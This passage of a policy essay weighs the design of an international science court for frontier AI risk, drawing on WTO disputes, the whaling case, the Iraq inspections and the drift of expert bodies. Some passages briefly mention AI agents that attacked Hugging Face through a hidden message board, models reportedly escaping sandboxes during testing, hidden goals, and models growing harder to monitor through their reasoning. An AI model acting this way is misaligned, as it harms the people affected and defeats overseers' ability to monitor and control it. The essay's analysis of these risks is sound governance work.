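The WTO's panel consulted six scientists, including ecologists and specialists in food safety. They wrote hundreds of pages and spent two days with the panel, according to the Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*. The panel still avoided deciding whether the crops were safe. It found that the EU had caused "undue delay", which breaks WTO rules regardless of the scientific evidence, and that national bans in six EU countries lacked a proper scientific basis. The second finding was easier to reach because the EU's own scientific committees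 had already assessed the products.

The EU complied in part. It approved a genetically modified maize in 2004, before the panel reported, so the panel made no recommendation about the general moratorium, according to the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*. The EU later settled with Canada and Argentina, but the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* lists the American complaint as pending.

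In 2015 the EU passed a law that lets its members ban the cultivation of approved crops for reasons such as land use or farm policy. Governments that had failed to justify their bans with evidence of danger could now use these reasons instead. This fits Kantrowitz's aim of keeping facts and values apart, though a critic might call it an evasion. A government that admits it is banning a crop for political reasons is at least more honest than one that invents a health risk. Governments could respond to a finding about AI in the same way, by dropping a disputed claim about danger and restricting a model because they don't want a foreign company to control it.

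### Whaling in the Antarctic

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, came closer to Kantrowitz's procedure in 2013. Australia had accused Japan of breaking the international ban on commercial whaling. Japan replied that its Antarctic hunt was research, which the whaling treaty allows.

Australia called two experts: Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist from California, and Nick Gales, who led its Antarctic science programme. Japan called one, Lars Walløe, a Norwegian scientist who had long advised on whaling. Lawyers cross-examined all three, and the judges questioned them too. Walløe conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they chose the number of whales to kill. His admission damaged Japan's case more than the same criticism from Gales could have.

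The judges, who were all lawyers, declined to define science. They asked whether the design of Japan's whaling programme was reasonable for its stated aims. Japan had planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. In the first seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, yet it did not change its aims to suit the smaller samples. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales and could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. In March 2014 the court ruled by twelve votes to four that the programme was not for purposes of scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

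Japan obeyed the verdict and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In October 2015 it withdrew its consent for the court to hear disputes about living resources of the sea. It then began a new programme that killed 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the whaling treaty, stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

A court for AI could ask the same question as the judges in the whaling case. It could decide whether a developer's tests support its safety claim without predicting whether AI will escape human control. It could ask how many trials the developer ran, whether the developer changed its conclusions when the tests went badly, and whether the tests could have revealed the danger. But states can usually withdraw from an international court, as Japan partly did, and a country with a large AI industry would have much more at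 stake than Japan had in whaling.

### The inspectors in Iraq

In November 2002 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give weapons inspectors immediate and unrestricted access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes, looked for signs of a bomb project, while a separate UN team looked for chemical and biological weapons.

Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, reported on March 7, 2003, that after 218 inspections at 141 sites, his teams had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also challenged two of the main arguments for a revival. Iraq had probably bought certain aluminium tubes for rockets, not uranium centrifuges, and documents about buying uranium from Niger were not authentic.

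Nine days later Dick Cheney, the US vice-president, said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had repeatedly underestimated Iraq. Its inspectors had indeed missed a secret programme before the Gulf War of 1991. The invasion began on March 20. American-led investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and not restarted it.

The finding still made the war harder to justify. Governments that opposed it cited the inspectors' progress, and the United States and its allies could not get the Security Council to authorise the invasion. But the United States had made up its mind and had the means to act alone, so it did not need the Council's approval.

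The court's judges would have less power than Mohamed ElBaradei had as head of the nuclear inspections in Iraq. Iraq admitted his inspectors while American troops gathered nearby, and nobody could put that kind of pressure on the United States or China. A government that feared a rival's AI might also attack the rival's data centres whatever the judges had found, just as the United States invaded Iraq even though the inspectors had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

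### Enforcing an AI treaty

The treaty bodies proposed for AI would need a way to deal with companies as well as governments. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, worries that a company could do forbidden research in a country with lax rules and profit from it elsewhere. He suggests studying the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave crimes.

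Pearce would borrow two features of the international court. It takes a case only when national courts are unwilling or unable to handle it properly, a rule called "complementarity". Members must also help with investigations. This would matter for AI because the data centre, the programmers and the company's headquarters might be in three different countries. He admits that the court tries people, not companies, and that a similar court for AI developers is politically unlikely.

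The criminal court's record supports that last point. By 2025 it had issued about sixty public arrest warrants, and about thirty of the people it wanted were still at large. Mongolia, a member, welcomed Vladimir Putin in September 2024 instead of arresting him. The Philippines arrested its former president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to The Hague in March 2025, after he had left office and fallen out with his successor. In both cases a national government decided for its own reasons whether to make the arrest.

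Neither the United States nor China has joined the International Criminal Court, and in 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on some of its officials. These two countries have most of the leading AI developers, so a treaty without them would cover little of the danger. If they did join, their own courts would get to decide most cases first, under the principle of complementarity.

Others think states already have a legal duty to act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) derives this duty from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, under which governments should not postpone preventive measures against irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. If this argument is right, a science court's advice could gain legal force indirectly, because another court could use it to decide what the duty requires. The International Court of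 Justice used the IPCC's reports this way in a July 2025 opinion on climate change.

But the opinion itself was not binding, and the hormone case shows the risk of relying on the precautionary principle. The EU had used the principle to defend its ban. The Appellate Body left open whether the principle was part of general international law, and held that it did not excuse the EU from producing a risk assessment. Druzin and colleagues also acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about what the principle requires.

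### Who can see the evidence

Developers hold most of the evidence about frontier AI, including their models' weights. These are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards, so companies have good security reasons, as well as commercial ones, to guard them.

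A court would rarely need its own copy of a model. To find out whether a model can break into networks, the court's experts could visit the developer's premises and test a version with the safeguards switched off. To find out why agents attacked Hugging Face, they would need the logs and the agents' instructions. A dispute about hidden goals would be harder to settle, because the experts might have to examine the model's weights and training process. In each case, the opposing advocates could agree on a test, watch it and argue about the results.

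In his September 12, 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These evaluators could give a court much of what it needs, but the limits both companies want to put on them might stop them from testifying.

A company's promise also does not bind its government. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It lost some of that access in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting the institute test it first, and told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* then cited a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic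 to withhold their new models until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. This was within two weeks of Amodei's and Altman's promises.

The United States lifted the block in October. On October 12, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

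If a close American ally with the best-funded testing institute of its kind can lose access, an international court could lose it more easily. Earlier in 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. A similar order could cut most of the court's judges and advocates off from the evidence halfway through a hearing.

The EU has more leverage than Britain because companies that sell in the EU are legally bound to answer its requests for information, and it can fine them for incomplete or misleading answers. The doubts about escapes during testing suggest that this leverage is weaker over models that exist only in an American laboratory than over those already on the market.

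A court without such powers could still discourage secrecy. When a government refuses to hand over information, WTO panels may draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the government's case. An AI court's judges could do the same when a developer refuses a reasonable test. They should be more careful when a government has forbidden the test, since the developer may have wanted to cooperate. In that case, the court could publish what it asked for and who refused.

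### Hearings and the pace of AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into an index of AI capabilities. Between February 2024 and June 2026, models stayed at the top of the index for a median of about seven weeks. The table compares this with how long other bodies took to assess disputed evidence. For the WTO cases, the time runs from the creation of the panel to the adoption of the verdict, based on the dates in the summaries *EC – Hormones* and *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

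| Procedure | Start and end | Length in weeks | Equivalent number of seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel's brief on Hugging Face | July to September 2026 | 10 | 1.4 |
| IAEA inspections in Iraq, to ElBaradei's report | November 2002 to March 2003 | 14 | 2 |
| WTO hormone case | May 1996 to February 1998 | 91 | 13 |
| WTO case on modified crops | August 2003 to November 2006 | 169 | 24 |
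| Antarctic whaling case | May 2010 to March 2014 | 200 | 29 |

Even the UN Panel, which held no hearing, took longer than a typical model stays in the lead. If a court had opened a case about GPT-4 when the model came out in March 2023, and had worked at the speed of the whaling case, it would still be hearing evidence in late 2026.

Some of these delays are avoidable. The panel on modified crops first expected to report by the end of March 2005. In its notice in Times Higher Education (2004), the panel explained that it needed more time to find and select experts, and that the parties had jointly asked for a delay. It moved the date to June and then to October, and reported in September 2006. A standing pool of judges and experts would remove the delay in finding experts, and firm deadlines would limit delays that the parties request.

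Nobody has timed a full hearing of the kind the 1976 task force designed. Two or three months is a plausible guess for its length if the judges were ready, the question worded and the evidence available. That would still be too slow for a release as quick as Astra's.

Courts can act faster by issuing provisional orders. Ukraine brought a case against Russia to the International Court of Justice on February 26, 2022, and the court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion 18 days later. Russia ignored the order. A science court could likewise publish a provisional finding within three weeks, based on a short exchange of statements, and correct it after a full hearing. Before officials had to decide, they would at least know which facts the two sides accepted.

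Full hearings make more sense for questions that stay relevant from one generation of models to the next. One is whether a type of test can detect a model's hidden abilities, since evaluators may use the same method on many models. Another is whether people can reliably monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, and its experts discussed the problem at a special meeting in October. A court could also examine whether common training methods give models goals that nobody intended, as the UN Panel's members fear.

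Findings about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, also stay relevant for longer. Once thousands of people have copies, nobody can recall them all, so a dangerous ability in such a model remains a problem long after better models have surpassed it.

Even a finding about a method can go out of date. A sandbox that holds today's agents may fail against agents better at finding bugs. The court should state the conditions under which it expects a finding to hold, such as the type of sandbox and the strongest model tested in it, and say what new evidence would reopen the case. If a stronger model then escaped, the judges could start from the statements both sides had already accepted and hear argument only about what had changed.

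## How expert bodies drift from their mission and widen their jurisdiction

Judges can state when each finding should expire, but governments would probably want the court itself to last for decades. Critics usually accuse long-lived expert bodies of losing sight of their mission and taking over matters that nobody meant them to decide. At least four different things can go wrong, and fixing one may not fix another.

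Jurisdiction creep occurs when a body gradually claims the right to decide a wider range of matters. Mission drift is a gradual change in the body's goal, which can happen without any change in jurisdiction. Capture occurs when an interest the body should be judging controls its decisions. Procedure can also become an end in itself, when officials keep following a rule that no longer serves its purpose. The table applies these four patterns to a court that governments set up to rule on whether frontier models could cause mass deaths.

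| Process | Sign | Example in an AI court |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction creep | The body decides matters outside its founding terms | Judges hear a case about whether chatbots harm schoolwork |
| Mission drift | The body measures its success differently | The yearly report counts hearings held and no longer counts findings that proved right |
| Capture | Mistakes mostly favour the same party | Wrong findings nearly always suit the largest developers |
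| Procedure as an end | A rule outlives the reason for it | Judges demand tests of a sandbox that no developer still uses |

Mission drift and wider jurisdiction need not go together. A court captured by companies might even hear fewer cases, because the companies would prefer to have no hearings.

### Budgets and bargains

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, developed the best-known theory of why public bodies grow. According to his 1971 book, as summarized in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (Weimer, 2013), the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, and no other body supplies the same service. The legislature pays a lump sum for the whole year's output, so the head can propose a large package and leave the legislature to accept it or get nothing.

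Suppose governments value a year of hearings at 10Q − 0.1Q² million dollars, where Q is the number of hearings. Each extra hearing is worth a little less than the one before. If a hearing costs $6 million, the governments do best with 20, which are worth $160 million to them and cost $120 million. The court's director would offer 40 hearings instead. These are worth $240 million and cost the same, so the budget doubles and the governments' gain of $40 million disappears. An auditor would find no waste, because all the money pays for real hearings.

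If a hearing cost only $3 million, the director would stop at 50, because the governments would pay nothing more for a fifty-first. The budget would be $250 million, but the hearings would cost $150 million. Niskanen called the difference "fat". In 1975 he added that officials cannot take this money home as profit, so they spend it on perks and easier working lives, and they hide it from the people who set the budget.

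The evidence for the budget-maximizing theory is weak. McGuire (1981), in *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies*, found no support in existing research for two of its predictions, about the demand for public services and for public employees. Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, concluded that most later tests also showed that the model had limited validity. In 2002 the political scientist Julie Dolan reported that senior American officials tended to want less public spending than the general public did. Weimer calls the record mixed and points out that any test has to make an assumption about how closely the legislature watches the agency.

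Niskanen accepted in 1991 that some officials are zealots who care about their bureau's output for its own sake. Zealots may be a bigger problem for a science court than empire-builders, because judges who believe that AI could kill everyone would want more hearings on AI even if their pay and staff stayed the same.

Governments that dislike a court's growth might still fail to reverse it. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) explains why, using the American House, Senate and president, each of which can block a new law. The same reasoning applies to three governments that must all agree before a court's mandate can change. Suppose they want 10, 20 and 40 hearings a year and settle on 20. If the judges then hold 30, the third government prefers this to the original deal and blocks any reduction.

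If the judges take on 50, all three governments think that is too many. But the third government prefers 40, so it would reject anything below 30, which is further from 40 than 50 is. Even though nobody's preferences have changed, the other two can't get back to 20.

This result assumes a single round of bargaining, and McCubbins and colleagues accept that governments that deal with each other repeatedly may find other solutions. They recommend setting limits in advance through rules about who may bring a case, what evidence counts and who bears the burden of proof. Legislators can also rely on "fire alarms", which are complaints from the people a law should benefit when an agency strays. This takes less effort than constant inspection, but complaints achieve little if legislators cannot agree on a response.

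Rules set in advance do not always work either. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, by Steven Balla (1998), examines a reform of how Medicare, the American health programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency running Medicare had to invite public comments on its plans, which in theory helps the groups Congress wanted to favour. But it responded more to the doctors who expected to lose money than to those who were supposed to gain.

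### Interests and habits

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule would bring five companies $100 million each and cost 100 million customers $6 each. The customers would lose $600 million in total, and the companies would gain $500 million. But no customer would hire a lobbyist to save $6, while each company would spend millions to get the rule. Stigler looked for this pattern in the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s, and found that limits tended to be looser where railways hauled freight over long distances and so competed less with lorries.

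The US vaccine committee shows how a government can take control of a body through appointments. Stigler's mechanism would still operate even if every appointment were fair, because the companies would supply most of the evidence, pay for the best advocates and employ many of the judges' former students. The people who might suffer from a missed danger would be spread across the world, and many would not know a hearing was taking place.

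Unlike Niskanen and Stigler, Barnett and Finnemore wrote about international bodies in particular. Their paper *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) traces many of these bodies' failures to ordinary bureaucratic habits. Officials need rules and categories to handle complicated work, but over time they may choose goals that fit the rules they already have. For example, United Nations officials came to treat elections as the sign of a successful peace mission, and held them in some countries where they were premature or made ethnic conflict worse.

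Small exceptions can also turn into normal practice. Before 1980, the UN refugee agency insisted that refugees should return home only if this was safe and voluntary. Critics say its officials then allowed one deviation after another until forced returns became more common. Judges on a science court might accept a shortened test once because a release was urgent, and later judges might accept it routinely, unaware that their predecessors had considered it too short.

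Barnett and Finnemore also describe how one task leads to the next. International officials who train a country's police find that the police need honest judges, the judges need lawyers, and the lawyers need a code of law, so the officials end up trying to rebuild the whole legal system. An AI court could expand in a similar way. To decide whether a model can break into networks, the judges would have to decide whether the test was reliable, which may depend on whether the developer's staff felt free to report bad results. Each step would be reasonable, but the court would soon be hearing evidence about how the company treats its employees.

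Barnett and Finnemore argue that three conditions make these problems worse: a vague mission, little feedback about results, and staff with the same professional training. A court for existential risk could easily have all three. "Existential risk" is a broad phrase, nobody can check whether a finding about extinction was accurate, and the people who know most about AI safety often know each other.

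### A court that needs danger

International courts usually decide for themselves whether they have jurisdiction over a case, and the statute of the International Court of Justice gives its judges this power. Otherwise any state that expected to lose could stop a case by denying the court's jurisdiction. But the rule also lets judges set the limits of their own authority.

A science court for existential risk would also be tempted to find danger to protect its budget. Suppose it hears twenty cases and finds no serious danger in any of them. It may have saved governments billions in needless precautions, but finance ministers would start to ask why they were paying for it. If it had found danger in five of the cases, it could justify next year's budget more easily. As with Posner's board, people would rarely discover a false alarm once a government had acted on it, while a missed danger could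 be obvious to everyone.

Other pressures work in the opposite direction. The governments with the largest AI industries might pay much of the budget, and they would not welcome alarming findings. Judges also sometimes turn down chances to enlarge their authority. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, accused the nuclear powers of failing to negotiate disarmament. Three of the cases, against Britain, India and Pakistan, went before the International Court of Justice. In 2016 the judges ruled that they had no jurisdiction because no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. In the British case they split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it.

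### From syphilis to oral history

Research ethics boards in the United States are a clear example of expert bodies whose jurisdiction widened. In 1972 the public learned that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for decades to study the disease. Congress responded in 1974 by requiring institutions with federal health funding to review their research on human subjects. The rules that followed covered any systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge. That description can include a historian's interviews with retired steelworkers, although the research involves only conversation.

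In *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), the historian Zachary Schrag found that officials had extended ethics review to the social sciences with little evidence of harm and little advice from social scientists. After protests, new rules in 1981 exempted most interviews and surveys. Yet by the early 2000s many universities were again sending oral historians to review boards. Some boards asked them to hide their subjects' names or destroy the tapes. These precautions protect patients in medical studies, but they defeat the purpose of an oral history when the subject wants a lasting record of what he did.

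The boards had a strong reason to be cautious. Federal officials suspended research at Duke University in 1999 and at Johns Hopkins in 2001 over failures in medical studies. A university that let one harmful project through could lose its funding, while a needless review took up only the researcher's time. In 2006 C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues complained in Science of "mission creep" and said the system rewarded attention to paperwork over hard ethical questions. The creep had become common within a few years, but it took about two decades for the federal government to correct it by excluding oral history, journalism and biography from its definition of research, in a revision that universities had to follow from 2019.

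### The World Bank's new missions

The World Bank made its first loan in 1947, lending France $250 million for reconstruction. Its founding articles forbid it to interfere in members' politics and allow only economic considerations to affect its decisions. Robert McNamara, its president from 1968 to 1981, made poverty its main concern and moved it into farming, health and population policy. From 1980 some loans required borrowers to reform their economies. In the 1990s its lawyers accepted that corruption and bad government could count as economic matters, which allowed staff to lend money to reform civil services and courts. Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2001 that the Bank's mission had become too complex to manage.

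The Bank also shows signs of mission drift. An internal review in 1992 found that the share of completed projects with unsatisfactory results had risen from 15% in 1981 to 37.5% in 1991. The review blamed a culture in which staff advanced their careers by getting loans approved, regardless of how the projects turned out. The new missions may have contributed, but the debt crisis and low commodity prices of the 1980s would have hurt many projects anyway.

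Barnett and Finnemore cite the anthropologist James Ferguson, who compared the World Bank's description of Lesotho with what historians and geographers knew about the country. He found that the Bank's economists had described the kind of problems the Bank knew how to solve. Similarly, if a science court's judges all came from cybersecurity, they could see every danger from AI as a security breach.

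### The end of the Appellate Body

Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could veto the verdict. Governments gave up that veto when they founded the WTO, so a ruling would take effect unless every member, including the winner, rejected it. In exchange, they gained the right to appeal to the seven-member Appellate Body.

In February 2020, the Office of the US Trade Representative complained that the World Trade Organization's appeal judges had missed their 90-day deadline, re-examined facts although appeals were limited to law, ruled on questions they didn't need to decide to resolve the dispute, and treated their own past rulings as precedents. The judges had also written a rule that let them keep hearing a case after their terms had expired.

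The most bitter dispute concerned "zeroing". Suppose a foreign company makes two sales in the United States, one at $10 below its home price and one at $10 above. On average, it is not dumping goods at unfairly low prices. But American officials counted the price difference on the second sale as zero, which gave an average of $5 of dumping and a reason for a tariff. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this method. The United States argued that the treaty left the choice of method to each government, and it could cite a clause requiring judges to accept any permissible reading. The judges thought only one reading was permissible. Trade lawyers still disagree about whether this was overreach, because the text is unclear.

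Three-quarters of the members could have overruled the judges by adopting an official interpretation, but they never did. That fits the argument of McCubbins and colleagues, since countries whose exports had faced zeroing preferred the rulings to the original bargain. The United States therefore blocked appointments, which it could do alone because they needed every member's consent. It stopped one reappointment in 2016 and all appointments from 2017. By December 11, 2019, only one judge remained, and an appeal needed three. A country that lost in the first round could then stop the ruling from taking effect by lodging an appeal that nobody would hear. The EU, China and others agreed on a substitute for disputes among themselves, but the United States did not join.

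### Growth that governments wanted

A body's wider jurisdiction is weak evidence of drift unless we know who asked for it. Governments pushed the World Bank into some of its new work. A 1989 US law, for example, barred the Bank's American director from supporting projects with serious environmental effects unless those effects had been assessed first. The political scientist Robert Keohane suggested to Barnett and Finnemore that international bodies often adopt bad policies because they are too weak to resist their members.

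Critics made a similar mistake about the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers and competition. They called it a runaway agency in the 1970s because it proposed sweeping rules, and the rarity of congressional hearings seemed to confirm this. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), by Barry Weingast and Mark Moran, argued that hearings would also be rare if Congress were firmly in control, because officials who fear punishment do what Congress wants. It concluded that the commission had followed the wishes of the senators who oversaw it, and ran into trouble when senators with other views replaced them. Weingast and two co-authors also explained why legislators cannot undo drift. The two arguments are compatible, since officials have little freedom while their overseers agree with one another and much more once they don't.

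New hazards can also justify a wider jurisdiction. A list of AI dangers from early 2023 could easily have left out agents that coordinate an attack through a hidden message board. If the judges' mandate had been limited to such a list, it would have been correct but unhelpful for them to refuse to hear about the Hugging Face break-in.

Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter's theory of regulators predicts restraint as well as growth. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), his study of the American drug regulator, he argues that officials try to protect a reputation for doing something well that nobody else can do. They welcome work that would strengthen that reputation and avoid work that might embarrass them. James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) gives the example of J. Edgar Hoover, who kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for many years because he feared that dealers would bribe his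 agents. Judges with a good record on sandbox tests might similarly decline a case about AI and employment. Less helpfully, they might also decline an important question about losing control of AI if they thought they could get it wrong.

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee is the best example of an expert body giving up power. The US National Institutes of Health set it up in 1974, when biologists feared that moving genes between species might create a dangerous microbe. The first rules, in 1976, banned some experiments and required sealed laboratories for others. Researchers then tested the danger. In one experiment they put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria, and the DNA in this form proved far less infectious than the virus. No laboratory reported the feared epidemic. On the committee's advice, the institutes relaxed the rules from 1978, and within a few years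 most experiments needed no special approval.

Critics said that scientists on the committee had relaxed rules that hampered their own profession. If so, the profession had captured its regulator, though the lack of accidents suggests that relaxing the rules was also correct. The committee gave up some powers as evidence came in, but it also took on new work. In the 1980s it began to review plans to put new genes into patients, a hazard that its founders had mostly left for the future. It lost its power to approve such trials in 1997, but in 2019 the institutes gave it a new name and a broader remit covering emerging biotechnologies.

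### The libertarian objection

Some critics think the only reliable safeguard is never to create an international AI body. In April 2023, Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel proposed an International Agency for AI in The Economist. Reason Foundation's reply, *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, rejects the proposal and argues that experts gain power by frightening people and offering to protect them, and sooner or later abuse it. The proposed agency would also have advised on misinformation and how to penalise it, so a president could have suppressed critics and attributed the decision to neutral experts.

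The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, has made a more detailed case. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, calls a global regulator "unwise and unlikely to work". He argues that major powers will not hold back while their rivals advance, and that precaution has hidden harms, such as higher prices, fewer new products and less learning from trial and error. He prefers constant communication between countries and "soft law", meaning informal rules and norms. R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023) adds that an AI agency would have to regulate the whole economy, because every industry uses AI, and would benefit today's leading companies, which could help write rules that raised their rivals' costs.

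Most of this applies less to a science court than to a regulator. A court that could not license or forbid anything could not directly raise costs for a company's rivals or regulate the economy. Companies would still have a reason to try to capture it, since a finding that a competitor's open-weight model was dangerous could be worth billions to them if governments then banned the model. The misinformation example is a good warning because the agency had a second, barely related job while it was still only a proposal. Politicians do use experts to avoid blame, which is another reason to publish dissents and lists of disputed facts.

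The Reason Foundation piece also rejects comparisons with the international agencies for nuclear energy and aviation, whose goals are measurable and whose members accept inspection. Nobody could inspect everyone who uses AI for purposes we cannot yet imagine. This is a strong argument against policing users but a much weaker one against testing the models of the few frontier companies.

Thierer warns of "threat inflation", which he describes as an attempt to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Applying that definition requires such an analysis, which companies and campaigners are poorly placed to provide. A court with an able advocate for the sceptics might do better. In a 2020 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer accepted that soft law is not enough for a genuine existential threat, one severe and probable enough to need binding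 law. Governments would then need a way to tell which threats qualify.

The libertarians have a stronger argument about how the court's powers could grow later. Governments could found a court that only states facts and then, after a frightening incident, give it the power to ban models. Nothing in the court's design could prevent that, but some safeguards could stop the judges from taking that power themselves.

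### What might keep a court to its task

The simplest way to limit the court's jurisdiction is a closed list of questions. The World Bank's articles ban political interference, and the WTO's rules forbid judges to add to or diminish members' rights, but these limits are general and each body was left to interpret its own. A specific question, such as whether a named model can take over networks under stated conditions, would leave less room for argument than a phrase like "threats to humanity". The list would also go out of date, a problem the political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson call "drift", in which a policy stays the same while the world changes around it. Governments, but not the judges, should therefore be able to add a question by a qualified majority.

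Expiry dates make governments decide whether a body should continue. Colorado passed the first American "sunset law" for state agencies in 1976, and within about five years most states had one. Legislators usually closed minor boards and renewed important ones, and several states dropped the reviews because they took so much work. Expiry did matter for the law that created independent counsels, prosecutors who investigated senior American officials. Congress let it lapse in 1999, after both parties had come to resent the prosecutors.

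But an expiry date also gives a hostile government a chance to close the court. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1989 that rules that make an agency easier to control also make it easier for later politicians to abandon the original bargain. If renewal needed every member's consent, a single country could block it, much as the United States disabled the Appellate Body. Requiring a two-thirds vote of members to renew the court every seven years would be safer.

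Outside review would take decisions about jurisdiction away from the judges who benefit from them, but the experience of independent counsels suggests that it may not stop jurisdiction from widening. In 1994 Kenneth Starr, an independent counsel, began investigating President Clinton's investment in Whitewater, a property venture. In January 1998 the attorney general asked a separate panel of three judges to extend his inquiry to suspected perjury about Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, and they agreed. Reviewers who see one request at a time may find each of them sensible, as with the steps from police to lawyers. They would do better to compare each new case with the founding list than with the last case they allowed.

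A court with no power to start cases cannot go looking for dangers when it has few cases. The WTO Appellate Body also lacked this power, but the United States still accused it of overreach. Its judges could expand their influence through how they answered the questions that governments brought. An AI court would therefore need a rule against making findings on points the parties had not raised. It would also need to let several kinds of party bring cases, such as governments, national testing institutes and developers. Otherwise, a powerful state could keep cases about its own companies from reaching the court.

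Published accuracy scores would supply some of the feedback that international bodies often lack. The World Bank's internal ratings showed that its success rate was falling, although they did not prevent the fall. Scores could also reveal capture. If an honest court's mistakes were equally likely to favour developers or their critics, the chance of 15 or more out of 20 favouring developers would be about 2%. But a court that was right 90% of the time would need about 200 findings to make 20 mistakes, which would take twenty years at ten findings a year. Judges could also improve their score by choosing easy questions, so someone else should select the questions.

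Judges appointed for a single case would have less reason to enlarge the court, because they would be gone before it grew. Tribunals that settle disputes between foreign investors and governments are also formed for one case at a time, and their rulings can conflict. In September 2001 a tribunal in London rejected most of an American investor's claims against the Czech Republic over a television company and awarded him no damages. Ten days later a tribunal in Stockholm, hearing a claim from a company he controlled about the same events, held the Czech Republic liable. The arbitrators also hope for further appointments, so they may still have a reason to please whoever brings cases. Choosing science-court judges by lot would remove that reason, and a public record of accepted facts would help later panels avoid contradictions.

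Temporary judges would also depend more on the permanent staff. In 2019, Joost Pauwelyn and Krzysztof Pelc compared the writing style of WTO rulings and concluded that the secretariat's staff had probably written much of them. A small AI court could have the same problem, because its judges would change every few months while the same officials prepared every file. The staff should therefore have fixed terms too, and the judges should write the reasons for their findings themselves.

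## What the records of nuclear, drug and aviation regulators show

Expert bodies can keep to their mission and still make mistakes mostly in one direction. A regulator that permits a harmful product faces angry headlines and hearings, while one that delays a good product seldom hears from the people it would have helped. Critics conclude that regulators are too reluctant to approve products. Reason's *How To Restrain the A.I. Regulators* makes this argument about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and predicts the same of any agency that licenses AI. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) says the victims of delay lie in "an invisible graveyard".

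Blame could change decisions a great deal. Suppose approving a bad drug would kill 100 people and refusing a good one would let 100 people die. To save the most lives, officials should approve any drug that is more likely to be good than bad. But if they are blamed for every death from a bad drug and only a tenth of the deaths from refusing a good one, they protect themselves best by approving only drugs that are at least 91% likely to be good.

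The critics need to show that agencies reject products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms. Slow approvals alone would not show this, since caution is sometimes worth the delay. If fear of blame is the cause, agencies should also speed up once the victims of delay become visible. Evidence that regulators let dangerous products through despite clear warnings would count against the argument.

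### Nuclear power before and after 1974

Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that the most powerful AI models might need a licence, and called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) "a great analogy". The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety since 1954. Critics thought it usually put promotion ahead of safety. In 1974 Congress split the commission and gave the safety work to the NRC, which opened in January 1975.

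| | Atomic Energy Commission, to 1974 | NRC, from 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors ordered | About 40 in 1973, the peak year, and 28 in 1974 | 13 from 1975 to 1978, then none for about three decades |
| New construction | Dozens of reactors approved | Several approved by 1978, then none until 2012 |
| Building cost per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars | About $600 to $900 for the cheapest, begun in the late 1960s | $1,800 to $11,000 for those finished after 1979 |
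| Worst accidents | Three deaths at an experimental army reactor in 1961; a partial meltdown near Detroit in 1966 | A partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, with no confirmed deaths |

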